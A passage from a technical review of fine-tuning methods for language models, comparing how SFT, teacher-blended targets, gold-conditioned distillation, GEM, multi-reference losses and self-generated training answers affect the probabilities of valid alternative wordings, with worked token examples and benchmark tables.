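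2. It blends the two models' predictions, by multiplying the student's probability for each token, raised to the power $1-\eta$, by the teacher's, raised to the power $\eta$, and rescaling.
3. It gives this blend the remaining $1-\gamma$ of the target.

Suppose a teacher gives "happy" 0.45, "glad" 0.35, "pleased" 0.19 and "sad" 0.01 after "I am". With $\eta = 0.5$, the target probabilities are 0.34, 0.53, 0.12 and 0.02, in the same order. "Happy" is now 21 times as probable as "sad" in the target, up from 10 times in the student's prediction. DFT would keep that ratio at 10 in its target because it takes alternatives only from the student.

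The teacher also helps with "Denver", to which DFT gives almost no weight. Because the student assigns this token a low probability, Target-SFT puts almost all the weight on the blend, where a teacher with information about the move can raise the probability of "Denver".

However, the blend always gives the reference token some probability on top of the trust $\gamma$, so the target for "glad" is always above the student's current probability. If training repeated one reference endlessly, Target-SFT would also end at a one-hot prediction. Xie and colleagues trained for a single epoch, which keeps Target-SFT far from that limit.

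In most runs, the teachers were instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The table shows average accuracy over 16 samples per question, on five mathematics or ten medical benchmarks.

| Subject and model | SFT | DFT's loss | Distillation | Target-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.7 | 32.9 | 30.8 | 38.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.9 | 37.3 | 25.8 | 39.5 |
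| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 38.6 | 41.9 | 47.7 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4 | 47.4 | 50.2 | 52.7 |

Target-SFT scored highest in all ten combinations of data and model, beating the next best method by 0.2 to 5.1 points. It scored higher than DFT's loss in every mathematics setting. On medical questions, it roughly matched SFT with Llama-3.1-8B, the only one of the four medical models for which DFT's loss did worse than SFT. One of the ten comparisons is unfair to SFT. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on a second mathematics dataset, Xie and colleagues sampled from the distilled and Target-SFT models at a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens and usually raises accuracy. In that comparison, SFT scored 40.6 and Target-SFT scored 49.5.

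The teachers had already been trained further, so part of the gain may be skill they passed on. Teachers whose own fine-tuning suppressed alternatives can also pass on narrow phrasing. The method takes a moderate amount of computation, because one pass of the teacher over the data is enough. Xie and colleagues stored only the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position.

Xie and colleagues also compare the two models token by token on three solutions. Of the reference tokens that were unlikely under the student, 37 were likely under the teacher and 178 were not. The 37 mostly maintained the answer's structure, while the 178 were mostly connecting words such as "First", "Thus" and "Therefore". This supports Liu and colleagues' view that many unlikely tokens are matters of style, although three printed examples can't establish the overall proportion.

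### The same model with the answer in its prompt

A model can serve as its own teacher when given information that the student doesn't have. In Zhu and colleagues' version, Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD), the teacher's prompt contains the question, the complete reference and a request to repeat it, while the student's contains only the question. Both predict each token of the reference from the tokens before it, and training moves the student's whole distribution toward the teacher's.

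Even a model that can read the answer often doesn't predict each token with near certainty. At some positions it gave probability to "mass" where the reference had "weight", or to "influenced" in place of "impacted". A teacher that has just read about the move to Denver will also give "Denver" a high probability, which the frozen pretrained model in a KL penalty can't do.

Zhu and colleagues examined about 200 training prompts for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from a dataset on calling software tools. They selected positions where the teacher gave the reference token a probability of at most 0.85, and excluded those that involved only formatting or how words split into tokens.

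| At these positions | Before training | Teacher | After SFT | After GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reference token | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Probability of the untrained model's top alternatives | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Four epochs of SFT cut the combined probability of the leading alternatives from 0.88 to 0.05. This is unusually direct evidence of suppression because it comes from the positions where the SFT gradient acts. GCD left the alternatives with twice as much probability as SFT did, but still removed most of it. The teacher is a slowly updated average of the student's weights, so it becomes more certain during training and the student never settles at 0.55.

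Some alternatives in the soft target are not paraphrases. Zhu and colleagues' examples include "get" for "create", which in a tool call could mean running the wrong function. The alternatives are words the teacher model predicts as plausible, and nobody checked whether each would have led to a correct response.

GCD had a higher average accuracy than SFT across tool use and three science tests for all four models tested, by 0.6 to 1.8 points. Most of the clear gains were in tool use, where Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 62.9% to 71.1%. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, though the advantage held over five training runs. On science, each method scored higher in six of the 12 comparisons. For the 3-billion-parameter model, label smoothing at five strengths improved tool use by at most about three points, compared with 5.5 for GCD, so the choice of alternatives seems to matter as well as the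 softness of the target.

For the news dataset, Zhu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 400 questions and answers. They trained on the rewritten versions and tested on the originals, so a model could score well only if what it learned carried over to another wording.

| Accuracy on recent news | Before training | SFT | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.5% | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.0% | 35.5% | 38.8% |
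| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.3% | 48.3% | 45.8% |

SFT did about as well as GCD on this test, and better with Llama, which suggests that it taught these models more than the wording of the references. GCD also learned facts that a strong KL penalty would have blocked, but this learning depends on the direction of the divergence. With reverse KL, accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 38.0% to 11.0%. The reverse-KL gradient on each logit includes the student's own probability for that token as a factor, so the logits of unfamiliar tokens hardly change, much as in DFT.

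GCD reduced forgetting only slightly. After training on tool use, average scores on five general benchmarks were between 0.04 and 0.8 points higher than after SFT, but still lower than those of the models before training. GCD also requires a second copy of the weights and, at each step, an extra forward pass through a teacher with a longer prompt.

### Correcting only the leading competitor

GEM, the method of Li and colleagues, needs no outside source of alternatives. Its simplest version follows from their two objections to how SFT moves logits. If the reference token is not the most probable token, this version lowers the most probable token's logit and raises the reference token's logit by the same amount, which is the step size times the most probable token's probability. The updates stop once the reference token is the most probable.

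After "I am", one step of size 1 lowers the logit of "happy" by 0.50 and raises that of "glad" by the same amount. "Glad" now leads with 0.50 to 0.30, and training at this position is finished. "Pleased" and "sad" barely change in probability, so almost all of what "glad" gains comes from "happy". The lead of "happy" over "sad" shrinks from 10 times to 6, slightly more than in one step of SFT, but SFT would continue training at this position.

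The version that Li and colleagues use in practice is a game with two players. One is the model, $f$. The other is a distribution $q$ that decides which tokens lose logits. The model raises the log-probability of the reference and lowers that of tokens drawn from $q$. Meanwhile $q$ maximises the model's log-probability for its own tokens plus $\beta$ times its own entropy. The best choice for $q$ has a simple formula, so the method needs no second network:

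$$q(v) \propto f(v)^{1/\beta}.$$

The logit of an alternative then falls by $q(v)$ times the step size, instead of $f(v)$ times the step size as in SFT. The two updates are identical when $\beta = 1$, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, only the leading token's logit falls. Li and colleagues use $\beta = 0.7$.

At the first step after "I am", this choice penalises "happy" more than SFT does (0.59 against 0.50), but it penalises "pleased" less (0.11 against 0.15) and "sad" less (0.02 against 0.05). GEM reduces the penalty on unlikely tokens, whether they are right or wrong, and increases it on the model's most likely token. Xie and colleagues' formula has to be extended to cover this, since the implied target for "happy" is negative.

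The benefit comes later, once the reference token is already likely. When it has reached a probability of 0.90 and a single alternative holds the other 0.10, the push against that alternative is 0.04, compared with 0.10 in SFT. When the reference token reaches 0.99, the push is about a seventh as strong as in SFT. It never reaches zero, so the practical version only slows the collapse, whereas the simple version stops it.

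With many references per context, the game settles at probabilities proportional to the writers' frequencies raised to the power $\beta$. If writers continue "Ice floats" with "because" 80% of the time, "since" 15% and "as" 5%, GEM settles at about 69%, 21% and 10%. This distribution is more even than the writers' own, which is the opposite of DFT's error.

When Li and colleagues tried the seemingly simpler method of adding an entropy bonus directly to the SFT loss, the model began to insert stray word fragments and foreign characters into its answers. The bonus acts most strongly on tokens with almost no probability, nearly all of which are nonsense.

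They compared GEM with SFT on Llama-3.1-8B after three epochs on UltraFeedback.

| Measure | SFT | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording across 32 answers (pretrained model: 73.6) | 71.1 | 75.4 |
| Chat answers preferred to GPT-4's, one sample | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| Chat answers preferred to GPT-4's, best of 32 | 47.3% | 50.4% |
| Programming problems solved, one sample | 32.7% | 32.6% |
| Programming problems solved within 100 samples | 75.5% | 82.5% |
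| Average loss on six general benchmarks | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |

GEM gave better results than SFT from repeated sampling without making the first answer worse, and it often needed only half as many samples to match SFT. Its extra distribution took about 2 GB of memory in a run that used over 100 GB. Li and colleagues report the same advantages for Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

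The first row comes closest to measuring paraphrasing, because it compares the words that different answers share. SFT lowered this score by only 2.5 points. The pretrained model had five examples in its prompt, which may have narrowed its answers too, so the true loss could be larger. The reduction in forgetting is about 80%, but this is only 1.2 points.

Wang and colleagues later tested GEM alongside their own method and ASFT, which is DFT with an added KL penalty toward the pretrained model. Their scores are averages over mathematics, programming and general knowledge, including results from repeated sampling.

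| Model and training data | SFT | DFT | GEM | ASFT | LP-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, UltraFeedback | 53.3 | 47.0 | 52.2 | 53.6 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, UltraFeedback | 57.3 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 60.0 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 33.2 | 22.1 | 33.3 | 31.3 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, mixed data | 58.6 | 52.3 | 57.4 | 60.3 | 65.3 |

GEM's average was close to SFT's. On Llama, it again solved more programming problems within ten attempts, but its first-attempt accuracy barely changed. On Qwen3-4B, it also did better when given ten attempts, but its first-attempt accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points. LP-SFT had the highest average in every row, though its lead was very small on Llama, where plain SFT was still better at mathematics.

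These benchmarks favour methods that change the model little. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B scored 66.8, higher than every method in the last row. UltraFeedback is meant to teach a model to hold a useful conversation, which none of the benchmarks test, so the averages are a much better measure of what each method preserved than of what it taught.

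## Training on more than one wording

Soft targets use a model's estimates of which other words would fit. Developers can instead collect or generate several correct responses to each prompt and train on all of them. The effect on any one wording depends on how the loss combines the responses.

### Averaging or adding up

Suppose people have confirmed that "happy", "glad" and "pleased" are all valid after "I am". One option is to average the usual loss over the three. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, use this objective with several equivalent answers $y_1, \dots, y_K$ to each question:

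$$L_{\mathrm{avg}} = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x).$$

In the example, the target gives each valid word a probability of one third. The gradient for each word's logit is the model's probability minus the target, so for "happy" it is 0.50 − 0.333, or +0.167. Training therefore lowers the logit of "happy", although it is one of the references. Each word appears once in the list, so the averaged loss is lowest when the model uses them equally often. If "happy" had appeared in five of ten references, its target would have been 0.50 and its logit would not have changed.

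The other option is to reward the total probability of the valid words, however the model divides it. Let $V$ be the set of valid words and $S$ their summed probability. Putting in the softmax formula gives

$$L_{\mathrm{set}} = -\log S = -\log \sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u} + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}.$$

The second term contributes $p(v)$ to the derivative for every word, as in ordinary SFT. The first term contributes $-e^{z_v}$ divided by the sum over valid words, which is $-p(v)/S$, but only if $v$ is valid. Therefore

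$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{set}}}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} p(v)\left(1 - \dfrac{1}{S}\right), & v \in V, \\ p(v), & v \notin V. \end{cases}$$

Rahman and Pokharel prove this in Proposition 2, for complete database queries or charts rather than words. Since $S$ is at most 1, the derivative for a valid word is never positive, so gradient descent never lowers its logit. The table shows how one step of size 1 changes the logits under each loss.

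| Word | Model's probability | Only "glad" as reference | Averaged loss | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 0.50 | −0.500 | −0.167 | +0.026 |
| glad | 0.30 | +0.700 | +0.033 | +0.016 |
| pleased | 0.15 | −0.150 | +0.183 | +0.008 |
| sad | 0.05 | −0.050 | −0.050 | −0.050 |

All three losses push "sad" down equally hard. They differ only in their effect on the valid words, and only the summed loss raises all of them.

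Higher logits still don't guarantee higher probabilities. The summed loss raises each valid word's logit in proportion to its probability, so the most probable word gains most. After 100 steps, the probabilities are about 0.65 for "happy", 0.25 for "glad", 0.10 for "pleased" and 0.006 for "sad". The wrong word, "sad", has almost disappeared, but "glad" and "pleased" are both less probable than at the start.

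The averaged loss thus matches the model to the frequencies in the list. The summed loss fits Joshi and colleagues' view of question answering, in which any correct response earns full marks. A model that always wrote "happy" would have a summed loss of zero and an infinite averaged loss.

### Why nobody can list every valid response

The summed loss suits Rahman and Pokharel's systems because they choose among about five candidates and can check each one automatically. For example, two database queries are equivalent if they return the same data. With everything else held fixed, replacing the single-reference loss with the summed loss raised exact matches with the annotated answer from 57.1% to 58.9% on the chart benchmark nvBench, and from 68.8% to 70.3% on Spider, a set of database questions. But this loss trained the network that picks a candidate, not the language model that writes the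 candidates. Rahman and Pokharel also say their method doesn't directly apply to free-form text without a reliable test of equivalence.

An explanation or a translation can have billions of valid wordings, and computing the summed loss would require the model's probability for each one. With a shorter list, the loss still penalises valid wordings that aren't on it. If the list contains only "happy" and "glad", one training step lowers the logit of "pleased" by 0.15, the same amount as in ordinary SFT.

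Training on even a short list of whole responses is awkward because their probabilities can be very unequal. If the loss is the negative log of their total probability, its gradient is a weighted average of the SFT gradients for the listed responses, and each response's weight is its share of that total. *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a programming task with two correct solutions. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave the dataset's solution a log-probability of −84.3 and its own solution −36.6. The model's own solution was therefore about $5 \times 10^{20}$ times as likely, so training with this loss on both solutions would in effect train on the model's own solution alone.

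The averaged loss gives every listed response the same weight. It is also easy to use, since developers only have to add the extra responses to the dataset.

### Several references in machine translation

In *Multi-Reference Training with Pseudo-References for Neural Translation and Text Generation*, Zheng, Ma and Huang (2018) trained a Chinese–English model on a million sentence pairs with one reference each, then trained it further on 4,667 sentences with four human translations each. The model scored 34.5 BLEU on test data when the further training used only the first translation of each sentence, and 35.2 when it used all four.

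They also generated extra references by merging the human ones wherever two words had similar meanings in context, then recombining the parts. Three translations of one sentence about Indonesia yielded 213 new ones. Training on up to 50 references per sentence raised the score to 36.0. Recombination can produce ungrammatical sentences, such as the caption "Two elephants try to a small entry", which came from a simpler version that merged only identical words.

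Using four references also meant four times as many training examples per epoch. One of Zheng and colleagues' variants avoids this by picking one reference at random for each sentence in each epoch. With the four human translations, this variant beat training on a fixed reference by only 0.17 BLEU on validation data. With ten references, some of them generated, the advantage was 0.77. With 50, it scored a point lower than training on a fixed reference, and the researchers suggest the references may have varied too much between epochs.

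The same comparison gave a much larger gain for image captions, from 26.3 to 29.0 BLEU with five human captions per image. Captions of one picture can mention different things, and they varied much more in content than translations did on Chitale and colleagues' scale. Part of the gain may therefore come from extra content. The captioning model also had not been trained on a million examples beforehand.

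Because training explicitly on billions of translations is intractable, Khayrallah, Thompson and colleagues (2020) sample from them in *Simulated Multiple Reference Training Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation*. A second model, trained to paraphrase English, rewords the reference one token at a time. At each position, the paraphraser's whole distribution over the next token becomes the training target, and a token sampled from that distribution continues the text. Each pass through the data therefore uses a new wording, except that half of the time training uses the original reference and the ordinary loss.

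This raised scores by 1.2 to 7.0 BLEU on all 12 of their datasets, which had between 8,000 and 47,000 sentence pairs. The benefit shrank as the data grew. For Bengali, it was 3.7 points with 25,000 pairs, 0.8 with 100,000 and an insignificant 0.1 with 132,000. Khayrallah and colleagues suggest that a large corpus already contains similar sentences translated in different ways. If so, those differing translations already provide much of the benefit of extra references.

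Using new wordings on each pass also mattered. Adding one fixed paraphrase of each reference to the data instead raised scores on ten datasets but lowered them on the other two, while the full method did at least as well on all 12. However, some of the gain may not come from protecting valid alternatives. The paraphraser was trained on a dataset built from more than 50 million Czech–English sentence pairs, so it also gave much information about English to models that had seen very little of it.

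Stronger paraphrasers haven't made this reliable. In *Learning from Many Voices*, Wu, Wieting and Smith (2024) used novels that several people had translated into English to compare extra human translations with language-model paraphrases as training data. The table shows BLEU scores for three translation models trained on the same source paragraphs.

| Training references | French, mT5 | French, OpusMT | French, Gemma | Russian, mT5 | Russian, OpusMT | Russian, Gemma |
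|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human translation | 41.4 | 33.5 | 28.8 | 31.9 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| Several human translations | 44.3 | 35.2 | 26.8 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 24.6 |
| One human translation plus paraphrases by Gemma 3 | 42.0 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 18.9 | 25.2 | 11.9 |

More human translations helped in five of the six cases, though they also more than doubled the number of training examples. The paraphrases helped in two cases and severely hurt performance in two. Wu, Wieting and Smith attribute the harm to errors and departures from the original meaning. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. With the number of examples held fixed, mT5 scored about 35 on French when the human translations of each paragraph were close in meaning and 19.5 when they were not. Extra references are useful only if they are true paraphrases, and a loss that averages over them doesn't filter out those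 that aren't.

### Tests on language models

Liu and colleagues considered this remedy before they chose to skip unlikely tokens. In a pilot, they compared SFT on one answer per prompt with SFT on three. Three answers helped slightly on MATH-500, but accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 34.1% to 33.5%. That benchmark has 198 questions, so the difference is about one question and is no evidence of harm. Liu and colleagues don't describe where the three answers came from, which matters a good deal given the results with machine-written paraphrases.

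They attribute the disappointing results to "conflicting gradient directions", but they didn't measure any gradients. Some gradients certainly conflict. After "I am", the reference "happy" raises the logit for "happy" by 0.50, while the references "glad" and "pleased" each lower it by 0.50. This conflict isn't a fault in itself, because it is how the averaged loss reaches the right frequencies. One could test the explanation by checking whether gradients from different answers to the same prompt oppose each other more than gradients from unrelated prompts do. Ren and Sutherland's results suggest they oppose each other less, since training on one wording made the probability of other wordings with the same meaning fall more slowly.

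Li, Dai and Li found a clearer benefit for a different purpose, detecting false answers. They sample several responses and compute semantic entropy, assuming that the responses will differ when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. This fails when the model gives the same false answer every time. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave ten identical responses for about 12% of its false answers on one dataset. They therefore had a language model write several versions of each training answer and check that the meaning stayed the same, then trained on all of them.

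The detection score is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen true one. Training on varied wordings beat ordinary SFT in seven of nine comparisons and raised the average score from 0.736 to 0.749. Responses became more varied in general, but their meanings diverged mainly when the model was wrong, apparently because the training reduced the model's confidence in answers it hadn't learned well.

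Work on reasoning reports larger gains from extra answers, but usually lets the dataset grow. In *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), increasing the number of verified answers per question from one to eight raised the average score of a model for text and images from 50.5 to 55.2. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) reports a benefit from several solutions to each programming problem, again with the number of problems held fixed. *OpenThoughts* (2025) recommends sampling more answers to make a dataset at least 16 times larger. These results show that adding correct answers to existing questions helps, but not whether it helps more than adding new questions with answers.

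Studies that fix the number of examples give a less consistent picture:

- *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) used 50 examples in every run. Ten problems with five solutions each did about as well as 50 problems with one.
- *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) used 7,408 examples of school mathematics to prepare a model for RL. Taking 463 problems with 16 solutions each gave results about 7% better, in relative terms, than taking 7,408 problems with one.
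- The even result that Yu and colleagues got with 500 and 16,000 problems doesn't settle the question for single references, because they sampled at least four solutions to every problem.

Training on several solutions per problem therefore did little or no harm in these studies, and in one of them it helped. But the 16 solutions in that study used deliberately different approaches, so the benefit may have little to do with phrasing, as in Hou and colleagues' work on solution methods.

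*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports contrary evidence from training Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-8B on long reasoning traces. With the number of updates held fixed, the models scored higher on competition mathematics and graduate-level science in every setting when they saw fewer examples more often. This result agrees with Ren, Wang and colleagues' comparison of 2,500 and 20,000 examples, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that repeating one wording does serious damage, at least to accuracy on long reasoning tasks.

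### Using the model's own correct answers

The summed loss doesn't need a complete list of valid responses, because its gradient equals the average SFT gradient over valid responses sampled from the model. A developer can therefore sample responses and train only on the valid ones. After "I am", 53% of the valid samples would continue with "happy", 32% with "glad" and 16% with "pleased". Averaging the SFT gradient over them gives the figures in the table's last column. The equality holds only if the samples come from the current model, so the developer has to draw new ones at every step.

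An approximation that takes less compute is to generate the answers once, before training. In *Selective Self-Rehearsal*, Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to answer questions from a document and to decline when the document didn't contain the answer. The model first answered every training question, and a larger model, Mixtral-8x7B, judged whether each response was acceptable. Acceptable responses replaced the reference answers, and the remaining questions kept theirs.

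This still trains on one response per prompt and still lowers every other token's logit, but by much less. At each position, the other tokens' logits fall by a total of $1 - p(r)$ times the step size, and $1 - p(r)$ never exceeds $-\log p(r)$. For a question about car insurance, the model's own answer had a log-probability of −2.4, so the decreases over the whole response add up to at most 2.4 times the step size. The reference answer said the same thing in 12 words and had a log-probability of −109.9, or about −9 per word. At a token that unlikely, the total decrease is almost the full step size.

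The table shows results for a model trained on MultiDoc2Dial, a dataset of conversations about documents.

| Measure | Before training | SFT | Selective Self-Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly answers or declines | 63.5% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| Share of the reference's words in its answers | 62.8% | 48.0% | 63.6% |
| Human rating out of 4, same dataset | 2.60 | 3.03 | 2.95 |
| Human rating out of 4, a different dataset | 2.47 | 1.83 | 2.78 |
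| Average change on four general benchmarks | – | −16.7 points | −2.3 points |

On the trained task, the two methods scored similarly, with SFT slightly ahead on two of the three measures. Selective Self-Rehearsal scored higher on the measure in the second row, but a longer answer can include more of the reference's words without being better. The large differences were outside the trained task. SFT lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, by 31 points, compared with 5.8 for Selective Self-Rehearsal. Some of that drop could be a change of style, since a model that has learned to reply in one short sentence may stop writing out its working, but it is still a loss to the user.

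In their 2025 paper, Gupta and colleagues add a step for questions that the model gets wrong. Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning, or S3FT, chooses each training response as follows:

1. The model answers the question, and the program keeps the answer if a judge finds it correct.
2. Otherwise, the model sees the reference and rewrites it in its own words, and the program keeps the rewrite if the judge finds it correct.
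3. If both fail, the program uses the original reference.

The S3FT paper compared S3FT with ordinary SFT and with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which relies on rewritten references. The same Mistral model was trained separately on GSM8K, short Python programs from MBPP, and reading comprehension with Natural Questions. Like SDFT, Gold-Conditioned Distillation shows the model the reference, but it trains on the resulting probabilities instead of a rewritten text.

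| Source of S3FT's training responses | GSM8K | MBPP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 49.5% | 30.2% | 66.0% |
| Model's rewrite of the reference | 42.1% | 32.4% | 25.6% |
| Original reference | 8.4% | 37.4% | 8.1% |

They tested each trained model on its own task and on four other benchmarks, for which the table gives the average score.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | SFT | SDFT | S3FT |
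|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Same task | 40.3 | 53.4 | 54.8 | 56.9 |
| GSM8K | Other benchmarks | 64.6 | 60.2 | 61.2 | 62.1 |
| MBPP | Same task | 22.2 | 32.8 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| MBPP | Other benchmarks | 64.6 | 61.9 | 63.1 | 63.6 |
| Natural Questions | Same task | 64.7 | 60.0 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| Natural Questions | Other benchmarks | 64.6 | 58.8 | 61.8 | 62.1 |

S3FT beat SFT on every task and lost less on the other benchmarks. On the trained task, SDFT's improvement over SFT ranged from 40% of S3FT's on GSM8K to 100% on Natural Questions. Since SDFT's rewrites are supposed to keep the reference's content, this is some of the best evidence that the wording of references matters. However, it supports a narrower claim than the one about paraphrases in general, because each prompt had only one wording, and the wording that helped was one to which the model already assigned high probability.

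### Judges and habits

All of these methods depend on a judge that accepts correct answers in any wording and rejects wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues compared final answers for mathematics and ran test cases for programs. In human checks, the mathematics judge was right on about 96% of 50 examples. For reading comprehension, they needed a language model as the judge, and it was right on 86% of 200 examples.

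The judge does more harm by accepting a bad answer than by rejecting a good one. A wrong rejection loses little because S3FT falls back on a rewrite or the reference, but a wrong acceptance reinforces an error that the model was already inclined to make. If the judge accepted everything, the model would learn nothing, because with $S = 1$ the gradient of the summed loss is zero. A judge that checks only the final answer also accepts faulty reasoning that happens to end correctly.

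Using a model as the judge can also distort the evaluation. For Natural Questions, Gupta and colleagues scored the trained models with Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model they had started from. It may give higher scores to answers in its own style, which S3FT preserves and SFT removes. The programming results are less open to this bias because they depend on whether each program passes its tests.

Training on a model's own answers could also narrow its wording. If the model always supplies its most likely answer, the reference after "I am" is always "happy", and SFT lowers the probabilities of "glad" and "pleased". Sampling the answers instead helps, but as the 100-step example showed, training on even the exact summed loss gradually shifts probability towards the leading word. Accuracy measured on one answer per question can't reveal this narrowing.

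*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) separates repeated wording from repeated problems more cleanly than the other studies. It trains copies of one model on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, for 140 updates of 32 examples each. Two copies train on the same 579 problems about eight times, one with the same solution text every time and the other with a new solution each time. A third trains on 4,480 problems once. All are then trained further on data not chosen to teach mathematics, such as general instructions. The paper concludes that repeated solutions make the learned reasoning fragile, and that the damage appears only during the later training.
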